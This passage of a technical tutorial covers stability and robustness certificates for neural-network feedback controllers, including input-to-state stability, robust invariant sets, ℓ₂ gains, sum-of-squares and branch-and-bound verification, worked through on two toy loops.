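|x(k)| ≤ 0.7ᵏ|x(0)| + (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …)d̄ ≤ 0.7ᵏ|x(0)| + d̄/0.3

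The effect of the starting state dies out, and the remaining error is at most d̄/0.3. As with sensor noise, small pushes that alternate in sign come close to this bound. Pushes alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 leave an error of 0.28, compared with a bound of 0.33, while a constant push of 0.1 leaves only 0.06.

Loop A contracts globally, but Loop B contracts only for |x| < 1.44, where the slope of its map is below 1. Beyond that range, the net restoring pull weakens as |x| grows, so the largest constant disturbance Loop B can withstand equals the pull at |x| = 1.44.

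Global convergence without a rate is not enough either. The loop x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh x converges to zero from every starting state, but its correction never exceeds 0.5, so a constant disturbance of 0.6 increases the state by at least 0.1 at every step. A certificate with a global rate also bounds the error under disturbances. The whole-loop certificate for Loop A gave |x⁺| ≤ 0.852|x| without a disturbance, so with one, the error is at most d̄/0.148, or about 6.8d̄. This is twice the bound from the slope calculation, but it requires no new computation.

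### Input-to-state stability and robust invariant sets

Loop A is input-to-state stable (ISS). *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) gives the definition for discrete time. Two functions β and γ must exist such that, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |d| before step k)

β increases with the size of the starting state and falls to zero as k grows. γ is zero at zero and increases with the disturbance. In Loop A, β is 0.7ᵏ|x(0)| and γ divides by 0.3. With d = 0, only the first term remains, so an ISS loop is also asymptotically stable.

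To prove ISS, we look for a function V that obeys

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −ψ(|x|) + χ(|d|)

where ψ and χ are increasing functions that are zero at zero and ψ grows without limit. V must also lie between two such unbounded functions of |x|. For Loop A, V = |x| works, with a right-hand side of −0.3|x| + |d|. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) points out that such a V resembles a storage function.

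Loop B can only be ISS locally, meaning that the bound holds only when the starting state and the input are each below a set limit. *Event-Triggered Observers and Observer-Based Controllers for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2015) states this definition for continuous time. The two limits depend on each other. If pushes in Loop B never exceed 0.3, the state converges to within 0.40 of zero from any start below 3.49, whereas the limit on the start was 4.9995 without a push.

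A robust invariant set is a set that the state cannot leave under any allowed disturbance. For Loop B, the interval [−r, r] has this property if the push never exceeds the pull at its ends, tanh r − 0.2r. Rounded down, the limits are:

| Interval | Largest push |
|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.561 |
| [−1.44, 1.44] | 0.605 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.564 |
| [−3, 3] | 0.395 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.199 |
| [−4.9, 4.9] | 0.019 |

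The interval that looked best without disturbances can withstand almost no disturbance. Maximizing the certified region therefore pushes its edge to where the loop has the least margin, so the optimization program must include the disturbance limit.

*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) derives such a limit from a convergence rate. Suppose that without a disturbance each step reduces V to at most q times its value, with q below 1, and that V changes by at most L per unit change of the state. A disturbance can then make V rise near the equilibrium, but it cannot do so where V is large. If

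d̄ < (1 − q)c/L

the state never leaves the set V ≤ c, and after finitely many steps it enters a smaller level set and stays there. For Loop B on [−2, 2], we can take V = |x|, q = 0.72, L = 1 and c = 2, which gives d̄ < 0.56. The table's exact limit is 0.564.

### Extra conditions for a local certificate

The whole-loop theorem relied on V falling at every step to keep the state in the region where the local sector bounds hold. That argument fails under disturbances, because any push away from the equilibrium raises V.

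Junnarkar and colleagues, in their 2026 work with branch and bound, derive matrix inequalities that close this gap for disturbances with |d| ≤ d̄. They require nonnegative numbers s and t such that, for all x, w and d,

V(x⁺) + (weighted constraint terms) ≤ sV(x) + t|d|²

sρ + td̄² ≤ ρ

The constraint terms are nonnegative while the activation bounds hold, so if V(x) ≤ ρ, the first line gives V(x⁺) ≤ sρ + td̄². The second line ensures that this bound is at most ρ.

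The activation bounds need their own condition. Suppose the bound for neuron i holds only while its input vᵢ has magnitude at most rᵢ. The certificate must then also contain numbers sᵢ and tᵢ with

vᵢ² + (weighted constraint terms) ≤ sᵢV(x) + tᵢ|d|²

sᵢρ + tᵢd̄² ≤ rᵢ²

The disturbance appears in this condition because it may enter a neuron's input directly, as measurement noise does. Without that path, tᵢ can be zero, and the condition reduces to the containment condition of the whole-loop theorem. Junnarkar and colleagues fix P and search for the largest ρ by bisection, because the product sρ would otherwise make the program nonlinear.

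For Loop B, take V = x², ρ = 4 and the sector [0.48, 1], which holds for |x| ≤ 2. With s = 0.74, t = 4 and a weight of 4 on the sector inequality, the first condition is

(1.2x − w + d)² + 4(w − 0.48x)(x − w) ≤ 0.74x² + 4d²

Moving everything to the right gives a quadratic form with the matrix

| | x | w | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.22 | −1.76 | −1.2 |
| w | −1.76 | 3 | 1 |
| d | −1.2 | 1 | 3 |

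Its leading minors are 1.22, 0.562 and 0.371, so the inequality holds. For |d| ≤ 0.5, the second condition holds because 0.74 × 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.96 ≤ 4. The state therefore never leaves [−2, 2], and the sector bound stays valid at every step.

### Finite energy and the ℓ₂ gain

The ℓ₂ gain, introduced in the first section, compares sums of squares over time. Engineers call the sum of all |d(k)|² the energy of the disturbance. A knock or a gust that dies away has finite energy, but a steady wind has infinite energy.

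The certificate above also gives a gain. Within [−2, 2], it implies (x⁺)² ≤ 0.74x² + 4d², and adding this up over time from rest gives

0.26 × (sum of x²) ≤ 4 × (sum of d²)

so the gain from push to state is at most √(4/0.26) ≈ 3.9. The bound needs the state to stay in the interval. Dropping the factor 0.74 and adding up again shows that x(k)² is at most x(0)² plus four times the energy so far. From rest, the state stays in [−2, 2] if the total energy is at most 1. From x(0) = 1.5, the limit is 0.4375. This is an alternative to the limit |d| ≤ 0.5, and either one is enough.

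The two limits cover different disturbances. A single push of 0.9 in Loop B is larger than any push the loop could withstand forever, so no bound for persistent disturbances covers it. The energy limit does, because the push has an energy of only 0.81. A constant push of 0.1 reaches an energy of 1 after 100 steps, and the energy limit guarantees nothing from then on. The state still settles at about 0.13, as we would expect from the bound for persistent disturbances.

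A gain bound that holds globally and over every finite horizon also limits the average error under persistent disturbances, but not the peak error. Dividing both sums by the number of steps shows that, if the loop starts from rest, its root-mean-square (RMS) error is at most γ times the RMS disturbance. Suppose Loop A, whose gain is at most 3.3, receives a push of 10 once every 100 steps. The RMS disturbance over whole periods is 1, so the RMS error is at most 3.3, but the state still jumps to about 10 after each push. Keeping a robot arm clear of a wall requires a bound on the peak, which ISS or an invariant set provides.

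For a constant disturbance, both claims are weaker than necessary. ISS bounds Loop A's error by 0.33 for any pushes of up to 0.1, more than five times the 0.06 error that a constant push causes. It also doesn't establish whether the state comes to rest. Constant disturbances move the equilibrium, so it is better to compare the loop's state with the new equilibrium than with the old one.

### Incremental gain and shifted operating points

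A network's biases act like a constant disturbance. The bias of 1 moved Loop A's equilibrium to about −0.69. If we still measure the error from zero, the loop with this bias has no finite ℓ₂ gain, because its state starts at 0 and moves away even without a disturbance.

The incremental ℓ₂ gain compares two runs of the same loop instead. Let the disturbances d and d′ produce the errors e and e′. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, the gain is at most γ if, for every final step K,

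sum of |e − e′|² ≤ γ² × (sum of |d − d′|²) + χ(x(0), x′(0))

where χ depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal. The biases cancel, and so does any constant load that both runs carry. The bound then limits the effect of variations around the loaded operating point, wherever that point is. The numerical bounds for the docking controller and the deep networks in earlier sections are of this kind.

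In Loop A, the difference between two runs obeys |Δx⁺| ≤ 0.7|Δx| + |Δd|, so the incremental gain is also at most 1/0.3. In general, the incremental gain can be much larger than the ordinary gain. For example, the function v sin²v never amplifies its input, but it has no finite incremental gain because its slope is unbounded. In Loop B, plain distance gives an incremental bound only within the contracting region. On [−1, 1], the slope of the map is at most 0.78, and the incremental gain is about 4.5 if both runs stay in that interval. According to the table, both runs stay there if they start there and neither push exceeds 0.561.

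The peak-size counterpart is incremental ISS, which *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) defines by applying the ISS bound to the difference between two trajectories and the difference between their inputs. In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) give an LMI that yields the necessary contraction rate for a linear plant with slope-restricted activations. If the LMI holds, the distance between two trajectories with the same disturbances, measured in the norm √(xᵀPx), is multiplied by at most ρ < 1 at each step. If the disturbances differ by at most δ in that norm, the trajectories end up within δ/(1 − ρ) of each other.

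Operators also move the equilibrium on purpose by changing a set point. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (Pauli, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) certifies a linear plant controlled by a network that receives both the state and a reference r for the output y. The controller adds an integrator, ξ⁺ = ξ + r − y, and feeds a multiple of ξ to the plant. Since ξ is constant only if y = r, any equilibrium has zero tracking error.

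With global slope bounds, a single LMI proves convergence for every constant reference and every starting state. A local certificate generally covers only one reference, because a new reference changes the neurons' equilibrium inputs and therefore their local sectors. However, if the network's only input is the tracking error r − y, that input is always zero at equilibrium, so the same ellipsoid works for every reference and moves with the set point. For other networks, Pauli and colleagues also derive a condition that covers a whole range of references. With this condition, a supervisor called a reference governor can adjust the reference while the loop runs, which enlarges the region of attraction.

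An integrator removes the error from a constant push in the same way. Add one to Loop A with a gain of 0.1:

x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.2 tanh(tanh x) + 0.1ξ + d, ξ⁺ = ξ − x

The equilibrium is x = 0 and ξ = −10d. Write η = ξ + 10d for the integrator's deviation, and write the plant and network terms together as σx, where σ lies between −0.7 and 0.5. With V = x² − 0.2xη + 0.11η²,

V(x⁺, η⁺) − V(x, η) = ((σ + 0.1)² − 0.9)x² − 0.01η²

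Since (σ + 0.1)² is at most 0.36, V falls by at least 0.54x² + 0.01η². The state therefore returns to exactly zero for every constant push, provided the actuator has enough range to cancel it. Integral gains usually have to be small. Gokhale and colleagues used LMIs to design low-gain integral controllers for contracting recurrent networks, and tested one on a learned model of two connected water tanks.

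### Trajectories that stay bounded but never settle

Incremental convergence alone does not keep the state bounded. In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + k, where k is the step number, the distance between any two trajectories halves at every step, but every trajectory eventually grows by about 2 per step. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, therefore distinguish incremental stability from convergent dynamics, which also require a bounded solution that all others approach.

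Wang and colleagues prove boundedness for neural network loops with biases and an uncertain block, under these conditions:

- Their whole-loop LMI has a solution, and the outside disturbance is zero.
- The activation functions and the uncertain block return zero for zero input.
- The block's incremental IQC holds when the term at step k has the weight ρ⁻ᵏ, for some ρ strictly below 1.

The weights in the last condition grow with time, so a surplus in the constraint at an early step cannot offset a large violation much later. The proof treats the biases as a constant disturbance and uses the margin in the strict LMI to absorb them. After rescaling V, it obtains

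V(ζ⁺) − 1 ≤ (1 − κ)(V(ζ) − 1) − (IQC term)

where ζ contains the plant and filter states and κ is a small positive number. When this inequality is repeated, the weighted IQC terms add up to a nonnegative total, and the excess of V over 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − κ per step. With ρ = 1, their theorem still gives incremental convergence, but the boundedness theorem no longer applies.

A loop can meet all these conditions and still not settle. Wang and colleagues' counterexample is the loop from an earlier section, x⁺ = (0.5 + β)x + b with β alternating between 0.1 and 0.2. Their published values, P = 0.245 with multipliers 0.533 and 1.418, satisfy the LMI. But a limit x\* would have to satisfy both x\* = 0.6x\* + b and x\* = 0.7x\* + b, which is impossible unless b = 0.

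A user can often accept a loop that keeps moving if the motion has a known bound. Suppose b = 1 and the gain β varies between 0.1 and 0.2. The average gain of 0.15 would put the equilibrium at 2.86. For deviations from this point, the variation in β acts like a disturbance of at most 0.05 × 2.86 ≈ 0.143, and the loop shrinks the deviations by at least 30 percent per step. By the ISS argument, the state then stays within 0.48 of 2.86 in the long run, for any sequence of gains in that range.

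Wang and colleagues restore convergence by assuming that at least one trajectory converges to a point, since all others then converge to the same point. Yin and colleagues satisfy this assumption by requiring the origin to be an equilibrium for every allowed uncertainty. In the counterexample, trajectories would also converge if β were unknown but constant, to a limit between 2.5 and 3.33.

A changing uncertainty moves the equilibrium only if the signal it acts on is nonzero at rest. For example, friction that varies with temperature does not move a pendulum's resting position if the friction torque is proportional to velocity, which is zero at rest. A varying motor gain does move it if the motor has to hold up a load, because the command is then nonzero.

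## What to do when no certificate is found

A solver can report "infeasible" for different reasons. The small-gain test fails for Loop A because splitting the loop discards too much information. The whole-loop program with the sector [0, 1] fails for Loop B because that description is too loose. No method can certify Loop A with an output weight of −1.6, because that loop is unstable.

The tests below usually distinguish these causes. They make sense only if the solver has shown that no solution exists. If it ran out of memory or stopped with numerical errors, a smaller program or better-scaled state variables may fix the problem.

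### Eigenvalues of the linearized loop

Near its equilibrium, a smooth network acts like a matrix J, its derivative at that point. For two hidden layers,

J = W⁽³⁾D₂W⁽²⁾D₁W⁽¹⁾

where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the slopes of the activation functions at their equilibrium inputs. The linearized loop has the matrix A + BJ. If one of its eigenvalues has magnitude above 1, the equilibrium is unstable and the search can stop. If all magnitudes are below 1, the loop converges from every state close enough to the equilibrium. A largest magnitude of exactly 1 leaves the question open.

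The matrix has to include filters, delays and the controller's memory, because any of these can destabilize the loop. If the certificate is meant to cover a set of plants, the extreme plants have to be tested too, because a single unstable plant makes the search fail.

The test may not apply to ReLU networks. If all biases are zero, every ReLU input is zero at the origin, where the function has a kink and no derivative. Take the loop

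x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7 ReLU(x)

A positive state x moves to −2x, and a negative one to −0.3x. The loop is globally stable, even though the slope of −2 suggests instability, because the state changes sign at every step and two steps together multiply it by 0.6.

### Diverging trajectories

A loop can pass the eigenvalue test and still fail to converge from some starting states in the region the user wants to certify. Finding one such state proves that no valid certificate exists for that region.

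Simulating from random starts is a slow way to find a counterexample to stability. It is often faster to solve x = f(x), where f is the closed-loop map, for a second equilibrium. In Loop B, this gives the equilibrium at 4.9995, which no certified region can contain. Solving x = f(f(x)) finds states that alternate between two values, as in Loop A with an output weight of −1.6.

Gradients can also guide the search. The user simulates a fixed number of steps and moves the starting state in the direction that makes the final state larger. In Loop B, raising the start from 4.5 to 4.6 raises the state after ten steps from 1.94 to 2.54, so following the gradient soon moves the start past 5.

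If the user finds a starting state from which the loop goes unstable, they can certify a smaller region or change the controller. If they find none, the loop may still be unstable somewhere, but a stronger certificate is worth trying.

### The whole-loop program as a diagnostic

If a small-gain or layer-by-layer test fails, the next step is to run the whole-loop program on the same controller. If that program succeeds, the user has a certificate, and the earlier test failed because it analyzed the system in separate parts.

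If a network is too large to run both tests on, the user can train a smaller one to imitate it and run them on that. If only the whole-loop program certifies the smaller network, the split is probably also why the large one was not certified. Restoring the cross term between the state and the network's output, as described in the section on splitting, may then be enough to certify the large network.

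If the whole-loop program also fails, the next step is to narrow the activation intervals. For a smooth network with a stable linearization, the program has a solution once the intervals are narrow enough. As the intervals shrink, both sector limits approach the activation's slope at the equilibrium. The sector inequality then makes each neuron's output nearly linear in its input, with that slope, and with large enough multipliers the decrease condition becomes the Lyapunov inequality of the linearized loop.

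A failure at very narrow intervals therefore points to a numerical problem or an error in the code, such as a wrong equilibrium or a missing factor of two. If the program fails only at wide intervals and no trajectory diverges, the description is probably too loose. Richer activation constraints are the first thing to try, but they cannot help if the loop has no quadratic Lyapunov function. The ReLU loop above has none, because V = px² rises from p to 4p when the state moves from 1 to −2.

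### Exact descriptions and polynomial Lyapunov functions

Korda removes both restrictions. The ReLU conditions from the section on activation functions, w ≥ 0, w − v ≥ 0 and w(w − v) = 0, together describe the function exactly. Functions with such an exact polynomial description are called semialgebraic. Korda also lets V depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. For the ReLU loop, with w = ReLU(x), we can take

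V = x² + 5w²

V falls from 6x² to 4x² for positive x and from x² to 0.54x² for negative x. V is quadratic in (x, w), but as a function of x alone it has different coefficients on the two sides of zero.

Korda searches for V using polynomials that are sums of squares, which are never negative. A polynomial p of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when p = mᵀWm for some W ⪰ 0, where m lists all products of the variables up to degree d. Since p is linear in W, an SDP can find W. The SDP requires the decrease of V, minus ‖x‖², to equal a sum of squares plus terms that the network's conditions make zero or nonnegative.

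tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so its description stays approximate. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose replacing it with a similar function, cv/√(1 + (cv)²), where c is a positive constant. In Loop B with c = 1, the network's output becomes w = x/λ, where λ = √(1 + x²). For V = x², substituting x = λw gives

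V(x) − V(x⁺) = λ²w² − (1.2λ − 1)²w² = 0.44w²(5 − λ)(λ − 5/11)

Since λ is at least 1, V decreases at every nonzero state with λ < 5, that is, for |x| < √24 ≈ 4.90. This interval is the exact region of attraction for the modified loop. The result does not apply to a controller already trained with tanh, because that controller is a different function.

Korda tested the method on random ReLU networks with zero biases, each controlling a linear plant. V was quadratic, and no polynomial in the program had a degree above 2. The table gives solver times on a laptop for networks with one hidden layer:

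| State variables | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 3.9 s | 59 s |
| 20 | 0.9 s | 11 s | 32 s | none |
| 30 | 1.4 s | 15 s | 59 s | none |
| 50 | 46 s | none | none | none |

"None" means that the modelling software took more than two hours to set up the program. The times exclude set-up, which sometimes took longer than the solve. A network with 30 layers of 20 neurons and a ten-state plant took 16 seconds.

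The program certified every stable loop in the test. But Korda built each plant to be stable without a controller, so the test leaves out the harder case of an unstable plant, such as Loop B's.

Higher degrees require much more computation. For a two-state plant with 64 neurons and one command, the program has 134 variables, because each signal appears at two successive steps. The matrix W has 135 rows if p is quadratic and 9,180 if p is quartic.

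### Regional sum-of-squares certificates

Limiting the conditions to a region creates a trap, which Detailleur and colleagues show with the unstable loop x⁺ = 2x. On the interval |x| ≤ 1/2, the function

V = (x² − 4)²/5

is nonnegative and falls by 4.8x² − 3x⁴ at each step, which is more than x² for every nonzero x in the interval. The SDP therefore has a solution although the loop diverges. V has a peak at the equilibrium, so it falls as the state moves away, until the state leaves the interval. A valid proof needs a V with its minimum at the equilibrium, or a separate proof that the state never leaves the region.

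Detailleur and colleagues support both remedies. They give a large family of functions with a minimum at the equilibrium, including functions of the neurons' outputs. They also give an algorithm that enlarges a region while proving that the state stays inside it. The algorithm starts from a small ellipsoid around the equilibrium, taken from the linearized loop, and repeats two steps:

1. It fixes the region's shape and enlarges the region as far as the SDP allows.
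2. It fixes the multipliers that appear in products with the shape, and looks for a new shape that contains the old region.

The region never shrinks, but the algorithm may stop before reaching the largest region that the method could certify.

One test of the algorithm used an unstable plant with two state variables and a command limited to the range from −1 to 1. The second state variable grows by 5 percent per step, and no controller can bring it back once its magnitude reaches 2. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLUs, plus two more ReLUs for the limit. It was trained on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller, which computes each command by optimizing a short forecast. With polynomials of degree 6, the algorithm stopped after seven rounds. The certified region was smaller than the set where the original controller can operate, but it included some states outside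 that set.

The other example is a damped mass on a spring, with a limited command and a controller built from two of the new activation functions. A quartic V proves global stability. As printed, however, V has no constant term but has linear terms of about 10⁻⁷, so it is slightly negative at some points very close to the equilibrium. The solver's tolerance was 10⁻⁶, which probably explains these terms. To get an exact proof, the user would set them to zero and recheck the inequalities.

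### Learned Lyapunov functions with branch and bound

V can also be a neural network, trained with a penalty for every sampled state at which V does not decrease. Training continues on the verifier's counterexamples until the verifier finds no more, as with the learned supply rates described earlier. Training may never reach that point, and it cannot if the stability claim is false, so the user should look for diverging trajectories before training.

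Loop B gives a branch-and-bound proof small enough to check by hand. With V = |x|, V falls at a positive state exactly when tanh x − 0.2x is positive. On an interval from l to h, this difference is at least tanh l − 0.2h. For the interval from 0.1 to 4.9, the bound is −0.88, which settles nothing, so the verifier splits the interval and tries again. After four splits, every piece has a positive bound:

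| Interval | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.019 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.239 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.344 |
| 1.3 to 2.5 | 0.361 |
| 2.5 to 4.9 | 0.006 |

Splitting the intervals further cannot extend this proof to zero. V does not fall at the equilibrium, so every interval that starts there has a negative bound. This is why the branch-and-bound checks in earlier sections left out a small ball around the equilibrium.

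Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute tighter bounds, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each axis into five intervals gives 625 boxes for four state variables and nearly ten million for ten. The method therefore suits plants with few state variables, such as the pendulum in the section on plant errors.

Reducing the number of variables saves the most work. Wang and colleagues learn a storage function and a supply rate for a plant, which must satisfy the dissipation inequality for all states x and all commands u. For a fixed x, the inequality is quadratic in u, so it holds for every u if a certain matrix that depends only on x is positive semidefinite. Training and verification can therefore work with states alone. With ten intervals per axis, a plant with four state variables and two commands then needs 10,000 boxes instead of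 a million.

### Why searching for weights and P together is hard

If the controller can still change, the solver can choose its weights together with P, but this makes the problem nonconvex. For example, the controller in Loop B can be written as u = −a tanh(bx). The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same controller, which stabilizes the loop near the equilibrium. The weights halfway between them, (0, 0), give no control.

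Linear controllers have the same problem. Take the plant x⁺ = u with two state variables and the controllers u = K₁x and u = K₂x, where

K₁ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and K₂ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

Both loops have the eigenvalue 0.5 twice and are stable. The average of the two matrices has the eigenvalue 1.5.

A change of variables makes the linear problem convex. Let R = P⁻¹ and N = KR. The Lyapunov inequality then becomes

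[R, N; Nᵀ, R] ≻ 0

which is linear in R and N. K₁ satisfies it with R₁ = diag(8, 1), and K₂ with R₂ = diag(1, 8). Averaging the R and N matrices instead of the controllers gives

K = (K₁R₁ + K₂R₂)(R₁ + R₂)⁻¹ ≈ [0.5, 0.22; 0.22, 0.5]

whose largest eigenvalue is about 0.72, so this loop is stable.

Junnarkar and colleagues' work on closed-loop dissipativity extends this idea to neural network controllers with memory. Their new variables include products of the multipliers with the hidden weights. They prove that, for a given supply rate and a fixed constraint on the plant's uncertain block, the resulting LMI has a solution exactly when some controller with as many internal states as the plant meets their dissipativity condition. Solving one SDP before training therefore shows whether any controller of this form can have such a certificate.

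The condition uses the sector [0, 1] for every neuron, so the controller's linear part must meet the specification by itself, as it must for a global whole-loop certificate.

### Training with a dissipativity condition

The training loop is the one described for the disk margin. When weights fail the check, SDPs project them onto nearby weights that pass. The nearest passing point can give badly conditioned matrices, so Junnarkar and colleagues accept a point up to 5 or 10 percent farther away, measured in the transformed variables.

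In one pendulum experiment, the reward penalized only motor torque, and the only measurement was the angle. Networks trained without a stability constraint learned to output zero, so the pendulum fell. The network constrained to guarantee stability had two internal states and 16 neurons. It incurred a tenth of the penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee, but took longer to settle.

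On the cart with the flexible rod, the constrained network again achieved a clearly higher reward than the linear controller with the same guarantee. The unconstrained networks achieved the highest reward, but they did not stabilize the cart in simulation. The constrained network's lower reward is therefore partly due to stability itself, which the reward function did not require.

On the pendulum, the average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with network size, from 0.00 with 8 neurons to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. A network with 32 neurons can represent everything that one with 16 can, so the higher cost must come from the training. Running the check only at every twentieth step saves time, but it raised the cost from 0.02 to 0.23.

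Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to move the weights grows with the sixth power of the total number of states and neurons. By this estimate, going from 16 neurons to the 64 in Yin and colleagues' pendulum controller multiplies that computation by about 2,400. The check alone takes about 155 times as much computation.

A penalty can replace the SDPs during training. When the largest eigenvalue of the dissipativity matrix is positive, Junnarkar and colleagues add a multiple of it to the training loss. On the pendulum, this worked about as well as the projections. On the cart, controllers trained with the penalty earned only about a quarter as much reward as those trained with projections, and smaller penalties produced controllers that failed the final check. The penalty itself guarantees nothing, but a controller that passes the final check has the same proof as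 one trained with projections.

### Implicit-network controllers

The controllers in these experiments are implicit networks, another name for the equilibrium networks mentioned earlier, whose neuron outputs solve w = φ(Dw + Cx + b). A feedforward network is the special case in which each layer receives signals only from the one before. The general form has more adjustable weights for the same number of neurons, but the equation may have several solutions or none. For x = 0, the single neuron w = tanh(2w + x) could output 0, 0.96 or −0.96. For activation functions with slopes in [0, 1], a positive diagonal Λ with

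ΛD + DᵀΛ − 2Λ ≺ 0

guarantees exactly one solution. For one neuron, this means D < 1. The condition is linear in Λ and the product ΛD, so it fits into the training SDPs.

An implicit controller usually solves its equation by iteration at every time step, and a fast loop may not leave enough time to finish. Requiring the appropriate entries of D to be zero during training gives an ordinary feedforward network, which needs no iteration.

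The 2026 controllers of Calafiore and El Ghaoui, including the leaky-ReLU example from the whole-loop section, are implicit networks without memory.

### Bounds by construction

Building the bound into the network's layers, as LipKernel does, takes the least computation of the ways to train with a guarantee. For Loop A's plant, the small-gain limit of 0.5 on the output weight does no harm. A weight of −0.49 gives a slope of 0.01 at the equilibrium, so small deviations shrink much faster than with the original slope of −0.7.

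For an unstable plant, a gain bound is not enough, and the network needs a stabilizing controller beside it. The Youla–Kucera parameterization, which Junnarkar and colleagues list among the alternatives to their method, combines the two. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, use u = −x + ψ(e), where ψ is the network and

e(k) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1) − u(k−1)

is the error of the model's last prediction. If the model is exact, e is simply the previous disturbance and does not depend on the network's commands. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.2x + ψ(e) + d, which is stable for any network with a finite gain.

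This freedom depends on the model's accuracy. If the plant's true coefficient is 1.3, e also contains 0.1x(k−1), and the network is part of a feedback loop again. Without disturbances, the loop is x⁺ = 0.3x(k) + ψ(0.1x(k−1)). It is guaranteed to converge if ψ(0) = 0 and the network's Lipschitz bound is below 7.

### Choosing the next step

The sizes and times in the table come from the experiments described here and in earlier sections, so they are examples and not fixed limits.

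| Result of the tests | What to try | Computation | Effect on the controller or the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linearized loop has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1 | Change the controller | Retraining | No certificate is possible without a change |
| Eigenvalues pass, but a distant start diverges | Certify a smaller region or retrain | Same program with narrower intervals | The certificate covers fewer starting states |
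| The split fails, but the whole-loop program succeeds | Keep the whole-loop certificate | Out of memory at 80 layers of 50 neurons on a laptop | None |
| The whole-loop program fails for a ReLU network | Sum of squares, beginning with quadratic V | Up to a minute for 500 neurons and 10 state variables, plus set-up; far more at higher degrees | None; tanh networks need new activation functions |
| The whole-loop program fails and the plant has few state variables | Learned V with branch and bound | Minutes to hours for a pendulum | None if only V changes |
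| No certificate, but the controller can change | Train with projections | An SDP at each training step; tested with 8 to 32 neurons | About a quarter less reward in the disk-margin test |
| The network is large, and the plant is stable or already has a stabilizing controller | Build the bound into the layers | Ordinary gradient training | Limits the network's gain |
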